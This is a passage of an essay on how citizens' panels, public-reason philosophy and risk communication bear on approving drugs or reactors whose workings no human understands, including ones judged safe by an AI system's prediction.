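None of these polls asked whether people would take a medicine that had passed its trials but that no scientist could explain. Their answers would probably depend heavily on the wording. The phrase "nobody knows how it works" sounds alarming, though doctors could have said roughly the same to patients about lithium.

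### What citizens' panels can do

Polls record what people think before they have had much reason to consider a subject. Several countries have instead given groups of citizens time and access to experts before asking their views. Denmark's consensus conferences are the best-known example. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up, recruited about 15 people without special knowledge. They prepared over two weekends, wrote their own questions, put them to experts in public and produced a joint report. The first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and farming. Parliament afterwards left genetically modified animals out of a national research programme.

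Britain copied the method in 1994, when a panel of 16 people assessed plant biotechnology. The panel gave the technology qualified support, but its report had little visible effect on policy. A panel of 15 or 16 people also can't represent a country, however carefully its members think.

South Korea used a much larger panel in 2017, when the government had to decide whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors. It chose 500 people from a telephone survey of about 20,000, and 471 stayed to the end. They studied materials from both sides for about a month, then spent three days together questioning experts. Their scores on a factual quiz roughly doubled.

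| Position | In the first survey | After deliberation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finish the reactors | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| Stop building | 27.6% | 40.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | – |

Support grew for both sides, so learning did not simply lead people to one view. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. The government finished the reactors and kept its plan to phase out nuclear power, so the panel affected policy.

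In 2016 South Australia's government asked a jury of about 350 people whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste for money. Two thirds said it should not do so under any circumstances. The jurors knew less about geology than the scientists who advised them, but much of their case didn't require that knowledge. They argued that the profit forecasts depended on unproven assumptions, that Aboriginal landowners had not consented, and that the government could not be trusted to manage the project. The government eventually dropped the plan.

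Learning more can also make people warier. During Britain's public debate on GM crops in 2003, the organisers followed 77 people who had not volunteered out of prior interest. After two weeks of looking into the subject themselves, they were more willing to accept that GM crops might bring some benefits, particularly in medicine and for poor countries, but also more worried about the risks.

These panels show that ordinary people can learn enough to ask experts hard questions, at least with good materials and enough time. But every panel heard from human experts who understood the science and could contradict each other. With an unexplained reactor, no witness would understand the theory well enough to say whether a full-size plant would behave like the model. A panel could still ask what the engineers had tested, who had checked the results and who would pay for an accident. It would judge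 fairness and trust nearly as well as the earlier panels did, but would be much worse at judging risks that nobody can measure in advance.

### Do people need reasons they can follow?

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is enough to make a decision legitimate. One side holds that a government may impose risks on people only for reasons that those people could understand and accept. John Danaher argued in 2016 that decisions by algorithms nobody can follow threaten legitimacy even if the results are better, because people can no longer take part in the decisions or effectively contest them. If a resident asks why the reactor is safe and hears only that a computer worked it out, she has to accept the decision without any reasons she could challenge.

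A strict version of this view would rule out most of modern government, since few citizens can follow the case for an ordinary reactor either. John Rawls, the best-known defender of public reasons, allowed citizens to appeal to the methods and conclusions of science as long as these are uncontroversial. He had basic constitutional questions in mind, but the same rule seems sensible for drugs. The rule lets people rely on science they can't follow, on the grounds that a community of scientists has examined and accepted it. If no human understands the theory behind a drug, no such community exists, although scientists may still agree about the drug's trials.

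Others think accountable institutions and a right to refuse are enough. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that patients can't give fully informed consent even to ordinary treatment, because nobody can describe or absorb everything relevant. In her view, consent protects people from force and deception. A patient needs honest answers, as much detail as she wants and the freedom to say no, but she doesn't need to learn pharmacology.

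This view usually assumes that some expert can answer the questions the patient leaves to others. If the regulators don't understand the product either, much depends on which questions they are expected to answer. An official who approved a skin drug without knowing how it works could still say how patients did on it and on a placebo, and how many liver failures would make the agency withdraw it. Most people can follow and challenge these reasons for the decision, and they would satisfy much of what the first side asks for. The two sides mainly disagree here if the first insists on knowing how the drug works, which medicine has often done without.

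Accountability is much weaker if an approval depends on a prediction that no human can assess. An official who approves a reactor on this basis can say only that an AI system predicted it would be safe. Voters could dismiss her after an accident, but nobody could question her judgement beforehand, because she hadn't judged the reactor's safety herself. One useful test is whether officials can name a result that would have changed their decision, since those who can't are only repeating the system's prediction.

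The right to refuse also varies with the product. A patient can decline a pill if she has an alternative and has been told that nobody can explain it, but she can't decline a gas in the atmosphere or a gene drive in the local mosquitoes. Products that people can't refuse are largely the same ones for which a regulator most needs theory, so the second view is weakest where explanations matter most for safety.

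Communities can sometimes refuse a project when individuals can't. Finnish law lets a municipality veto a nuclear facility on its land. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, voted 20 to 7 to accept a permanent store for used nuclear fuel. A veto like this gives residents power and gives the company a reason to answer their questions. It doesn't help people in the next town, or those who will live in the area in a thousand years.

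### Informing people without persuading them

Much of the research on public attitudes treats agreement with scientists as success. Nick Light, who led the study of seven issues, said that attempts to teach people the science they lacked "haven't worked very well", according to Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*. He meant that they hadn't brought people closer to the scientific consensus. That is a fair way to measure persuasion, but to find out whether people are informed, researchers should ask whether they know the facts that matter to them and can choose according to their own values. Someone who understands a drug's effects perfectly but refuses it, for example, is still well informed.

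A true statement can persuade people and still inform them badly. In 1995 a British committee warned that certain contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the following year. If women had been given both numbers, they could have seen how small the danger was and decided for themselves.

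Information about what a treatment does can help people choose well even if it doesn't explain how the treatment works. In 2009 Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz published an experiment with two heartburn drugs, one clearly more effective than the other. Some people saw advertisements with the usual small print, while others saw a simple table of how many patients each drug had helped and how many had side effects. With the table, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% without it. The table would have been just as useful if nobody had known how either drug worked.

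A similar table for an unexplained drug would need a few more lines. These could include a statement that scientists can't explain why the drug works, a list of common medicines that nobody has tested alongside it, and the largest risk of liver failure that the trials have not ruled out, even if no trial patient had liver failure. Leaving this information out would be riskier, since rumours can fill the gap, as they did before the lattice results came out.

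Officials may fear that such honesty will destroy trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested a similar concern in five experiments published in 2020, with 5,780 people in total. People trusted a number only slightly less when it came with a range. Saying that nobody understands a product admits much more uncertainty than giving a range does, so it might reduce trust more. But an agency that hid this would be asking patients to trust it on false grounds, and would find it very hard to regain their trust once they found out.

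An explaining assistant could write these tables, and an agency could check each number against the trial records without understanding the drug. The agency should judge the assistant by whether readers can state the drug's benefits, risks and gaps in testing, not by how many agree to take it.
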